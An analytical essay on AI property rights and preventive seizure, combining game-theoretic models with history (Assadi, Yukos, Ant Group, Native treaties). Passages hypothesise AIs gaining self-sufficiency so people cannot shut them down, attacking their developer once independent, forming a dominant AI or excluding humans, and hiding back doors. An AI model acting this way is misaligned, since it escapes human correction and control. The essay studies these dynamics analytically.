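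The seizure model gives the same result. Suppose that half the output would survive a seizure and that people now receive half of current output through trade, more than the 38 per cent they need. If the state is certain that this will continue, waiting is worth 5.5 and seizing 4.4. But if it thinks that AI holders may stop buying human work next period, leaving it with only what it could then get by force, it will wait only if it puts the chance of trade continuing at about two in three or higher. If instead it is sure that trade will continue for a time and then end, it will wait only if it expects at least eleven more periods of trade.

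The case for seizing AI-held property can grow even while trade is at a record high. If AI holders bought a robotics company that could do most of the work they now pay people for, a government would have a new reason to seize their property before anyone had lost a job. A country whose hospitals run on AI services also has more to fear from the end of trade than a country that never used them, and it may decide to take over the servers while it can still run them.

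An AI holder that fears seizure has a reason to buy the means to repair its own servers and generate its own electricity, so that people cannot shut it down by refusing to work. Each step towards self-sufficiency makes it less vulnerable to a strike or blockade, but also reduces the income that people can expect from it, which was the state's best reason to leave it alone.

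## Whether property rules protect AIs as a shared convention

Trade protects AI property only while people have something to sell. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi makes an argument that would protect owners who are weak, disliked and economically useless. He mainly asks whether AIs would take human property, but his reasoning might also give a state reason not to take AI property.

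### Property as a focal point

Assadi thinks people respect property partly because of affection and force, but also because property is a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. A shopkeeper fills her shelves because she expects customers to pay, and customers expect one another to pay.

Seizing everything from one group upsets these expectations because every other owner must wonder whether she will be next. Frightened owners stop working and investing, so even a seizer whose own property is safe finds less to buy. Seizure therefore harms the seizer even if the victims cannot fight back and have nothing to trade. If human work became worthless and people lived off their investments, AIs that took those investments would still weaken the rule that protects their own property. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, Assadi's does not depend on AIs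 wanting to buy human labour.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly 1 trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win a civil war over it. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason they don't do this is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property and cause an economic catastrophe.

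The gain from seizure is small in this example, though. American households own about 170 trillion dollars, so a seizure that lowered the value of everything else by 0.6 per cent would cancel it. The other states could also leave Alaska alone without fearing a catastrophe.

Assadi cites War Communism as evidence that expropriation can be catastrophic. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. By 1921 large-scale industry produced about a fifth of its 1913 output, and Lenin abandoned the policy. War had also wrecked the economy, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the seizures caused. The case also cannot show whether taking from one group frightens other owners, because the Bolsheviks targeted almost every owner.

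### How much alarm it would take

Seizing AI property could alarm other owners and still be worthwhile. In the ministry's country, AIs start with 5 per cent of national wealth. Their holdings double every three years, while everyone else's stay constant. Suppose the state takes all AI property and shares it among its citizens. They gain if they receive more than their existing property loses in value because of the alarm.

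| Year of seizure | AI holdings | Fall in other wealth that cancels the gain, if seized assets keep their full value | The same, if they keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 6 | 20 | 21% | 11% |
| 12 | 80 | 84% | 42% |
| 15 | 160 | No fall is large enough | 84% |

The convention protects AI holders best when they own little, but Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on their owning enough to make conflict a bad choice. Unless the alarm caused by expropriation grows as fast as AI wealth, the protection weakens as AI holders come to rely on it.

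The table also leaves out the state's fear of a stronger AI. In the seizure model with endless periods, alarm adds to the cost of seizure, and the state would wait only if alarm and the other costs together came to eight periods of the AI holders' output. If AI-held assets produce 5 per cent of national output, this equals a permanent loss of about 4 per cent of everything else the country produces. Alarm could be that large, but it would have to last. The model also assumes that AI output never grows, and with growth the required loss would be larger.

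### Turning the argument round

Assadi's argument does not require the owners to be human. He argues that property rights owe more to coordination than to innate human values, citing the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers who made successful hunters hand over their catch. If he is right, a state that does not like AI holders will still leave their property alone as long as it expects that seizing it would frighten other owners.

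Assadi accepts that his argument fails if those who might seize property can settle on a different rule, such as reserving property for a single dominant AI that would not need anybody else's confidence. Such an AI could emerge from a feedback loop of self-improvement. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, producing an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows. Assadi thinks recent values are about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent, because during the loop the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate all their own data. Anthropic has since reported that its models write most of its code, which is evidence that AIs are taking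 over research work but does not establish the value of r.

A government is much closer to this exception than any AI, because it makes the rules and does not expect anyone to legislate against it. It refrains from seizing property because it needs taxes, loans and votes from owners, and a seizure might frighten them. A government that could fund itself from seized data centres would need these owners less.

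AIs that coordinated far better than people might also band together and exclude people. Assadi doubts that such AIs would have no coordination problems left, since even rational parties have private information and cannot always bind their future selves. Reading each other's code would not solve these problems, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Assadi adds that large differences in skill do not usually lead to seizure. Amazon can organise hundreds of thousands of people, but it does not seize the property of a man selling ice cream on the beach.

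The ice-cream seller is a poor guide to the ministry's case, though, because he and Amazon are both subject to a state that would stop Amazon from robbing him. If the state itself wants the ice cream, only the convention protects him.

AIs might settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and that mixed groups of people and AIs could be as natural a coalition as AIs alone. He thinks that denying AIs rights would sharpen the divide between people and AIs, and points out that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

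This last exception weakens the argument most when the argument is used to protect AI property from humans. The law today already allows only people and their companies to own property, and several American states have banned AI personhood by statute. A government that took AI property would be returning to a familiar convention, so other owners would have little reason to worry that their property might be taken too.

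### Seizures from marked groups

Assadi uses the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor associated with the lines about how "they" came for one group after another, to illustrate the danger of the line moving. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime targeted Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His story supports Assadi's warning but also the main objection to Assadi's argument, because Niemöller felt no alarm while the victims belonged to a group he considered separate from his own.

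The closing of the English monasteries is a large-scale test. They held perhaps a quarter of the country's land when Henry VIII's government began to close them in 1536. The first statute covered only houses with an income below 200 pounds a year, and praised the larger ones as places where religion was well kept. By 1540 the government had closed the larger ones too. Under Edward VI, the Crown took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead. Religious institutions therefore had good reason to fear that the Crown would take their property next.

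Other landowners showed no such fear. Gentry and merchants bought the monastic land from the Crown, usually at about twenty times the annual rent, which gave a yield of 5 per cent a year. A buyer who wanted a 3 per cent return must therefore have put the yearly risk of losing the land at 2 per cent or less. Official rents understated what much of the land could earn, so buyers may have allowed for somewhat more risk, but they were clearly not in a panic. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let the buyers keep their land. The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that parishes with former monastic land went on to develop more innovative farming and more industry, which they attribute to owners now being able to buy and sell the land.

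In 1942 the United States Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, around two-thirds of them citizens. Families had to sell farms, shops and boats in a hurry, and many lost what they left behind, although the government did not formally confiscate most of their property. A study for a federal commission in the 1980s estimated uncompensated property losses at between 41 and 206 million dollars in 1945 prices.

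National output rose by nearly a fifth that year because of war production, and wartime controls held back private investment, so we cannot tell from the totals whether the removal frightened other owners. The behaviour of neighbouring farmers is more informative. Growers' associations in California, whose members competed with the victims and did not expect the same treatment, had lobbied for the removal. An official of one association in Salinas admitted to a magazine that their motives were selfish.

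Uganda supports Assadi better. In August 1972 Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asian residents ninety days to leave, and his government then handed out more than 5,000 of their firms and farms. By the end of the year he was also taking over British-owned companies. Industrial output fell sharply over the following years. Alarm over the seizures was only one cause. The army's violence frightened everybody, and few of the new owners knew how to run the businesses. In the 1990s a later government returned many of the properties, partly to attract investors.

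Other owners could see a limit to the English seizures but not to the Ugandan ones. Landowners sat in the Parliament that passed the English statutes, and many of them bought the seized land. Amin ruled by decree, so no one could be sure where he would stop. A parliament that took AI property by statute, after a public debate and for reasons that applied only to AIs, would probably frighten human owners no more than Henry VIII's seizures frightened the gentry. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite against AIs if some AIs do something very frightening, and they do not think AI rights would prevent this.

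If the state seized the property of only the largest AI holders, the rest would be alarmed. They would be in the same position as the larger monasteries in 1536, when the Crown began dissolving the smaller ones. They would have reason to hide their assets or move them abroad, which could provoke the next seizure.

### Whether there are two sides

The objection depends on a clear line between AIs that own property and everyone else. Assadi thinks seizure is most likely when a powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets another. He considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of a rational total seizure. Rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians for about 12,000 years, and they had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. Even the Mongols and the conquistadors did not take everything from the peoples they conquered. Assadi expects property to be much safer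 if many kinds of AI develop gradually and join organisations alongside people.

People might therefore protect AI property if they had a stake in it. Suppose an AI holder owns 60 of the 100 shares in a data-centre company and human pension funds own the other 40. If the state cancels the AI's shares, the funds own the whole company. They gain if the company keeps more than 40 per cent of its value after the AI leaves, and lose if it keeps less. If the state instead keeps the AI's shares, the funds lose whenever the company's value falls. A government looking for allies would cancel the shares, and the AI's partners might then behave like the Californian growers.

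Creditors are no more reliable. If the funds had lent the company 40 per cent of its value, they would have first claim on what was left, so they would lose nothing unless its value fell by more than 60 per cent. The best defenders of an AI's property would be people whose income depended on that particular AI continuing to work willingly.

Assadi's essay suggests that these people might be AI developers. If AIs could demand wages, a company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI wanted to pay it back. Assadi sees this as a commercial reason to solve misalignment. It would also give developers a reason to defend the AIs' wages. But a developer would switch sides if the state offered to return its AI as property, because the developer could then keep all the AI's earnings.

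Mixed ownership may protect AI holders more by slowing the power shift than by gaining them human allies. The state can command human directors and engineers, so the growth of a company that has them reduces the state's chance of a successful seizure less than the growth of a company run entirely by AIs does.

Rivalry among AIs has a similar effect. AIs that compete for the same customers and chips may have no more reason to help one another resist the police than rival airlines do. But the state would need to be very sure that they would stay divided because, as with hidden strength, a chance of about one in fifty that they would act together could be enough to make it seize their property. It would have little assurance that copies of one model with the same goals would stay divided.

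The human side also includes more than one player. An AI will probably deal first with the company that built it. While the AI depends on that company's engineers and chips, a surprise attack may gain it too little to be worthwhile, but attacking could become its best choice once it can manage without them. The company's choice differs from the state's because the company might lose the market to a competitor if it shut down its best AI.

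States may also differ on whether expropriating AIs is in their interest. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew the legal protection of France's Protestants, and within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg was offering them land and tax relief. About 20,000 moved there. A state that shelters AIs that hold property could gain in the same way.

Suppose two countries each host AI-held assets worth 100, and each expects to gain 40 in taxes and wages by leaving them alone. If only one country starts seizing assets, 60 per cent of those it hosts move to the other country before it can take them. A seizure has a 90 per cent chance of capturing whatever is left.

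| | Country B respects AI property | Country B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A respects AI property** | A 40; B 40 | A 64; B 36 |
| **Country A seizes** | A 36; B 64 | A 90; B 90 |

Each country does best to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is respecting AI property or seizing it, but both end up with more if both seize it than if both respect it. Competition between states therefore protects AI holders only while the states fail to cooperate. A treaty against AI ownership would end that protection, and the countries would have good reason to sign one.

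A preventive motive strengthens the protection in one respect. A ministry that wants money can be satisfied with 36, but one that fears a stronger AI gains little by driving most of the AI's assets into a rival country, where they will keep growing. The rival country must already be open to those assets, however. In the seizure model, the state seized the assets at once when it expected half of them to leave in the next period.

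### Law as a signal

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that, even with contract rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside trade. The same point came up in an online discussion of *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights. One commenter asked why people would not just pass a law to confiscate AI wealth. The reply was that confiscation would still be an equilibrium, but people would give up the gains from trade.

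The more long-run trade is worth to each side, the less confident it needs to be that the other will trade. With the payoffs in the trading game, a player who values long-run trade at 5,001 should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other will. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000, and to 10 per cent if it is worth 14,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the standard tests for choosing between equilibria favour cooperation because it brings far higher payoffs. One of these tests is risk dominance, which in this game favours the choice with the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to attack or cooperate. In the three-round example in their appendix, attacking brings either 2 or 10 and cooperating brings either 0 or 12, so both average 6. They describe cooperation as the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but on these numbers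 the two are tied. One more round of trade would break the tie in favour of cooperation.

Because the choice can be this close, anything that makes each side more confident in the other is valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs private law rights could do this even if the law could not change the payoffs, because it would signal that people intend to cooperate. The signal would be stronger if people granted the rights early, while AIs were still weak. People could simply force weak AIs to work and keep everything they produced, so only people who meant to cooperate would be likely to share the proceeds through contracts.

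An early grant would help to prevent a war that neither side wanted. It would do less to stop preventive expropriation, because the ministry's official does not doubt that the AI holders are peaceful today. AI holders could also learn the state's present interests from the grant, but they would learn little about how those interests will change by year fourteen, when the state's chance of winning is about to fall, and the danger comes from that change.

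Law can coordinate the people a ministry would need to carry out a seizure, though, such as judges, registrars, police officers and engineers. Salib and Goldstein think that judges would be unlikely to defy written law to protect an AI, even if they saw the wisdom of doing so. The same deference to written law would protect AI holders once the law recognised their title. An official who expected her colleagues to refuse an unlawful order would find it safer to refuse as well. This would restrain a ministry acting alone, but not a parliament that changed the law first.

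The wording of the law also affects how clearly it sets AI owners apart. If AIs owned property through the same registers, company forms and courts as everybody else, human owners might see an attack on an AI's title as an attack on rules they use themselves. A separate code for AI property, with its own register and ceiling, would make AI power easier to monitor, which might reassure a ministry worried about that power. But the ministry could also use the register to identify what to take, and all other owners would be confident that they were not on it.

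## What past power shifts and seizures show

Legal wording may affect how tempting seizure is, but a cautious AI holder would also want to know how often parties losing power have struck first. States have the longest record of this, and political scientists have tried to measure it.

### How often declining states go to war

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) ran the first general statistical test of the preventive motive, measuring it in pairs of states and estimating its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present when wars were fought, but it did not consistently make war more or less likely. Both findings can hold if states often lose ground to their rivals and usually do nothing about it.

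Levy, in *Preventive War*, doubts that statistical studies that combine armies, industry and population into a single index can capture what leaders fear, because they miss sudden changes in strength. Japan went to war in 1904 partly because Russia was about to complete the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel did so in 1956 partly because Egypt had bought Czech weapons the year before. Neither the railway nor the weapons would change a general index much.

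Leaders also act on forecasts, but most data sets record only the power that states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson therefore built a statistical model that predicts each state's future chance of winning a war. They found that a rise in that predicted chance made a rival more likely to start a war. Their result supports the preventive logic where Lemke's did not, and the different measure of power is a likely reason. Even so, war between any two states is so rare that its yearly probability can rise a great deal and still be small.

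*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extended Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and found that higher interest on government debt made war more likely. In its model, the most dangerous power shifts are improbable but extreme. For AIs that hold property, a small chance of a sudden leap in ability would then be more dangerous than the steady growth on the ministry's graph.

Britain and the United States are the usual example of a peaceful power shift. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the American economy was about the same size as Britain's in 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913. The Royal Navy was far stronger than the American fleet for most of that time, and Britain had occasions to use it. In 1895 President Cleveland threatened to settle Venezuela's border with British Guiana himself. Britain accepted arbitration, agreed in 1901 that the United States could build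 and control a canal across Central America, and then moved warships home from the western Atlantic.

Britain had to worry about Germany, and Levy notes that when there are several great powers, a state that fights one rival weakens itself against the others. The presence of several powers also gives a state a better chance of finding allies later. A government with foreign rivals might leave AI holders alone for the same reasons. In addition, American demands were limited, and Britain could meet them one at a time, which is the strategy favored in Fearon's model of gradual concessions.

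The shift was also slow. The American share of the two countries' combined output rose from about 50 to 70 per cent in 43 years, less than half a point a year. In the ministry's case the AI holders' share rises by almost four points a year. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. The peaceful cases are therefore mostly shifts that bargaining could manage, and hardly any were as fast as the one the ministry faces.

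AI holders would also start from an unfavourable position. *Unfair Fights* (Schub, 2017) examined rivals that were seeking nuclear weapons and found that the risk of war was greatest when a dominant power faced a weak but rising one, not when the rising state was about to draw level, as scholars had long thought. The seizure model gives a similar result. In the two-period example, a state whose chance of success is about to drop from 0.9 to 0.6 seizes, because seizing is worth 1.7 and waiting at most 1.5. If its chance is about to drop from 0.6 to 0.3, it waits, because seizing is worth 1.1 and waiting up to 1.2. A state that has just granted AIs the right to own property would have a chance of success near the top of that range.

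Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. He suggests that elected leaders may hold back partly because they answer for a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. An official who expects to leave office in year four has little personal reason to act on a danger that arrives in year fifteen.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

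Strikes on nuclear facilities resemble the ministry's choice more closely than wars do. The target is a building that may have an innocent use, and the attacker wants to act before the owner becomes too dangerous to attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on the facilities of states without nuclear weapons since 1941, most of them during wars that were already under way. His survey also covers countries that seriously considered a strike. Outside ongoing wars, the main cases are these:

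| Country considering a strike | Target | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | No strike; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Plans existed, but Egypt did not use them |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Asked for American help and did not get it |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Bombed the Osiraq reactor |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off |
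| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No strike |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Negotiated a freeze instead |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Bombed the reactor at al-Kibar |

Two of the eight cases ended in a strike. The true proportion is probably lower, because governments keep such discussions secret and an abandoned plan is easier to hide than an air raid. But counting only air raids leaves out covert methods. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* covers preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, including assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks, and finds that they increased overall. Assassination was the most common method. A state that feared AI holders might likewise damage their chips or turn away their engineers long before it sent police to seize their property.

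Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic target and divergent foreign policies each raised the probability of this. Their estimate for earlier violence is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If this is a change in log-odds, as in a logistic regression, a violent history multiplies the odds by about seventeen. Because there are so few cases, the margin of error runs from a little over two to more than a hundred. A team that reran the original data and code in 2020 got the same number, which rules out a calculation error but not a fault in the data.

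An earlier version of the study, a 2009 discussion paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps, reported that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Leaders' own accounts suggest that these fears did matter. Fuhrmann quotes an Indian worry that the world "would condemn us", and President George W. Bush wrote that he declined to bomb the Syrian reactor because of the likely "severe blowback". Such accounts are weak evidence, since a leader who never felt threatened enough to strike can always say afterwards that the consequences would have been too severe.

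The finding about violent history matters because, in the endless seizure example, a good record helps an owner only if it makes the state about 98 per cent sure that the owner will keep its promises. States seem to reach that level of confidence in some rivals. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. AI holders that had never harmed anyone might therefore be safer than the model implies. But Britain and America had fought as allies and shared a form of government, while Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AIs whose goals conflict with people's. One serious attack by any AI might also give a government the kind of violent history that is associated with strikes in the data.

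Iran is a further case. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked it together in February 2026. These attacks followed direct fighting between Israel and Iran, as the study would lead one to expect.

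The danger also appears to peak late. Cross-national research summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) explains the timing with a model in which the observing state cannot see the programme's progress clearly. It waits until success seems imminent, so it sometimes waits too long and sometimes attacks by mistake. An AI holder would similarly be most at risk of seizure when it was about to run its own electricity supply, and a rumour that it was about to do so could be enough to trigger one.

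Norms can restrain leaders too. After the Soviet Union built its bomb, some American officials wanted to attack it before its arsenal grew. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators" (Carnegie Council, *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*), although the United States launched one against Iraq in 2003. AIs that hold property could expect less protection from this norm than the Soviet Union did. The norm forbids unprovoked killing, whereas a parliament could cancel an AI's title to property by vote. Voters whose legislators have passed bans on AI personhood by large margins are unlikely to find that repugnant.

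### Rulers who fear being replaced

Disputes within a country also resemble the ministry's case, because the government confronts owners who live under its own laws. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why some rulers block growth that would enrich their countries and treasuries. They argue that new industries can also weaken a ruler's hold on power. Rulers who expect to be overthrown by the people whom growth enriches would not expect to collect the extra taxes.

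Acemoglu and Robinson found that rulers have the most reason to block new industries when they are fairly secure but could lose their position to newcomers. A ruler who is almost impossible to remove can allow new industries safely, and one who faces strong competitors has to allow them because blocking growth would hasten his fall. Their examples of blocking include Austria under Francis I and Russia under Nicholas I, whose governments resisted railways and factories partly because they feared the workers and merchants who would come with them. Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War in 1856, because a backward army had become the greater danger.

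Blocking takes nothing that anybody already owns, so it is not expropriation, but it serves the same purpose and the government loses much less by it. A government that foresaw the ministry's problem could refuse to let AIs own anything. Its choice might depend on its neighbours, as it did in Russia. A country whose rivals were growing rich by trading with AI holders would lose more by refusing.

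Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier paper, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), studies a commitment problem that rulers solved. In nineteenth-century Europe, the poor could sometimes threaten revolution, usually when the economy was bad and crowds were easy to organise. The rich could promise to pay higher taxes and fund more generous relief, but they would have no reason to keep paying once the crowds went home. Giving the poor the vote took future tax decisions out of the hands of the rich, so the promise no longer depended on their goodwill. Earl Grey, whose government widened the British electorate in 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

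In this comparison, the AI holders correspond to the rich and the state to the crowd. The rich made their promise believable by handing over control as well as money, and AI holders might do the same by giving up their power stations. The comparison does not imply that AIs should have votes.

Acemoglu and Robinson add that a permanent threat can make political reform unnecessary. They point to Germany, where a strong socialist movement kept up the pressure and the government built a welfare state without giving up control of parliament. We can add a recurring threat to the endless seizure example. Suppose that the state does not weaken for good, but has a fixed chance in each later period of being as strong as it is today. The AI holders hand over everything when it is strong and nothing when it is not. Waiting is then worth 1 plus 9 times that chance, and seizing is worth 8.9, so the state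 prefers to wait only if it expects to be strong in at least 88 per cent of later periods.

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico doubt that fear explains why Britain extended the vote. They argue that much of the British elite wanted reform because politicians with larger electorates would spend less on patronage and more on sanitation and other public works. If this is right, British reform is a weaker example of a binding promise, since those who gave up power expected to benefit.

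### Yukos and Ant Group

Two governments have recently acted against private owners whose wealth was growing quickly. In 2003 Yukos, an oil company controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, pumped about a fifth of Russia's oil. Khodorkovsky was paying for opposition parties, had raised official corruption with President Putin in a televised meeting, and was negotiating to sell a large stake to an American oil company. Police arrested him that October. The tax authorities then claimed more than 20 billion dollars from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main production unit to an unknown bidder for about 9 billion dollars, and within days Rosneft, the state oil company, owned it.

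The government called this tax enforcement, which would make it punitive rather than preventive. Yukos had used regional tax shelters aggressively, but so had competitors that survived. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the company's rights to a fair hearing and to its property, but it did not find that the tax case was a mere pretext. In 2014, however, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that the main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded its former shareholders about $50 billion. Russia lost its final challenge in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and has not paid.

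Prevention and opportunity probably both played a part in the seizure of Yukos. Other companies' oil money would have been just as useful to the government, but their owners mostly stayed out of politics and kept their property. Fear of Khodorkovsky's growing influence explains why the government chose Yukos, and why it acted before an American company could buy a stake and make the assets harder to seize. But if fear had been the only motive, arresting him and breaking up the company would have been enough. The transfer of its best oilfields to Rosneft suggests that the government also wanted the oil.

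Ant Group, founded by Jack Ma, ran China's largest payment app, Alipay, and arranged loans worth about 2 trillion yuan, nearly all funded by other institutions. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to start. Regulators made Ant restructure as a financial holding company and hold more capital. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent, and that July regulators fined the company about 1 billion dollars. Ant then bought back shares at a valuation of about 79 billion dollars, down from more than 300 billion before the halted sale.

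The restrictions on Ant look preventive, although their timing suggests punishment for Ma's speech. Banks would have borne most of the losses if Ant's borrowers had defaulted, so officials had a reason to restrain the company that had nothing to do with Ma. The owners kept their shares in a company worth about a quarter of its earlier value, while the state removed Ma's control and slowed the company's growth. A state might treat AI holders the same way, limiting how powerful they could become while leaving them title to their property.

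Ant's case is also evidence of how far alarm spreads. Over the next year Chinese regulators took action against ride-hailing, gaming and private tutoring companies, and Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value. Many owners evidently thought they might be next, and unlike the English buyers of monastic land, they could not tell where the state would stop.

These cases leave open how a ministry would treat AI holders. Khodorkovsky and Ma were individuals whom the police could detain, and their companies would have carried on under new managers. Both governments could therefore act easily and when they chose. An AI holder that could not be arrested would be harder to curb this way, which gives a government reason to act earlier.

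### When the stronger side broke its promises

The ministry's official fears that AI holders will abandon today's terms once they are strong enough. The United States abandoned its terms with Native American nations in this way. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, in *Raid or Trade?* (1994), treat each side as choosing between fighting for land and bargaining for it. Bargaining leaves both sides with smaller losses when they are fairly evenly matched and each knows the other's strength. As one side's advantage grows, it has less reason to bargain.

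The evidence is a count of treaties and battles in each decade. In the early republic, treaties were frequent and seldom more than a few dozen battles took place in a decade. In the 1860s and 1870s there were hundreds of battles, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations, after the United States had ratified about 370 treaties.

To explain the change, Anderson and McChesney emphasise who bore the burden of the fighting as well as the settlers' growing strength. Early on, local militias did much of the fighting, so the people who wanted the land risked their own lives. After the war with Mexico in the 1840s, the country kept a larger professional army. Taxpayers elsewhere funded it, and its officers had careers to advance. War became less of a burden for those who stood to gain from it. An AI holder that could fight with machines would be in the same position, as is a government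 that can send police to seize a data centre.

The treaty counts make the early period look more peaceful than it was. American officials obtained many treaties by threats, bribery or signatures from people who had no authority to sell, so some of what the data record as trade was really seizure. Disease had also killed much of the Native population before many of these negotiations began.

The treaty protecting the Black Hills meant little once the balance of power had changed. In 1868, after Lakota fighters and their allies had forced the army to abandon its forts along a trail to the Montana goldfields, the United States promised that the hills would remain part of their reservation. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the land. No court was able to stop the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, which came to more than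 100 million dollars with interest. The Sioux have refused the money and still want the land.

The history also suggests that trade can restrain a stronger party while it needs the weaker party's work. Fur traders could not easily replace the skills of Native hunters, so they had reason to keep them alive and willing to work. Farmers and miners wanted the land and had no use for the people on it. In terms of the seizure model, the weaker side's income fell towards zero just as the stronger side's chance of winning rose. People would be in the same position if AI holders came to want their land and electricity but not their work.

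Native nations sometimes fought before the balance of power shifted further against them. In the early nineteenth century the Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a confederacy to stop further sales of land, because he expected the settlers to keep coming. His alliance collapsed after he died in battle in 1813. An early strike helps a declining party only if it stops the growth it fears, and a victory for Tecumseh would probably have delayed American expansion without ending it, because the United States already had more than seven million people by then.

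### Governments and AI developers

No government has seized property from an AI, because no AI owns any. In February 2026, however, the United States government threatened to compel an AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to 200 million dollars, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to allow any lawful use. If it refused, the department would either label it a risk to the military supply chain, which would cut it off from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

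Anthropic did not give in. The department applied the supply-chain label, which it had reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and the litigation continued.

The government did not take Anthropic's property, and it mainly wanted more use of the company's product, not to prevent the company from gaining power. A state that feared the company's growth would probably not have demanded to rely on it. The government's two threats were also inconsistent, because one treated Claude as too dangerous to buy and the other as too valuable to do without. But the dispute was partly preventive, because officials objected that a private company could decide what the armed forces were allowed to do, and that objection grows stronger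 as the military comes to depend on the company.

AI holders could take some comfort from the result, because a court protected, at least for a time, a private owner that had defied a powerful government. But Anthropic had advantages that an AI holder might lack, including human employees, investors and customers who would object if the government destroyed it. The government could also turn to another supplier, since OpenAI agreed to terms with the department within hours. A government that could buy the same service from a more compliant AI would have little need to compel an AI holder, but it would also lose less by seizing that holder's assets.

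An order under the Defense Production Act tells a company's staff what to do with a product, without needing the product's consent. If the AI owned itself, the same order would demand forced labour from the AI, and the state might find it easier to seize the chips. The Anthropic dispute is therefore better evidence of how governments treat a company whose product they want than of how they would treat an AI whose economic power they fear.

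### Seizures that never happened

Historical rates of seizure are hard to interpret because people act to avoid the seizures they expect. Suppose a hundred owners are growing richer, and forty of them live under governments that would take their property if they grew large enough. If thirty-five of those forty foresee this and sell up, emigrate or stay small, only sixty-five owners keep growing, and five of those lose their property. A historian studying the owners who kept growing would find a seizure rate of about 8 per cent, although 40 per cent of the original owners faced the danger.

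The same thing happens with power shifts between states. Some rising states never enter the data because the threat of attack deters them from arming, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Others make concessions early enough to keep the peace. Even if preventive logic had governed many decisions, we might therefore expect Lemke's finding that the preventive motive had no consistent effect. Under Powell's condition, conflict is certain only when a shift is too large for the available payments to cover. Most shifts are small, so averages across the data would show little.

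There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because historians write more about seizures such as that of Yukos than about cases in which a nervous government left a rich person alone. Famous cases therefore make seizures look more common than they are, and a government that relies on them may overestimate how normal its own plan would be.

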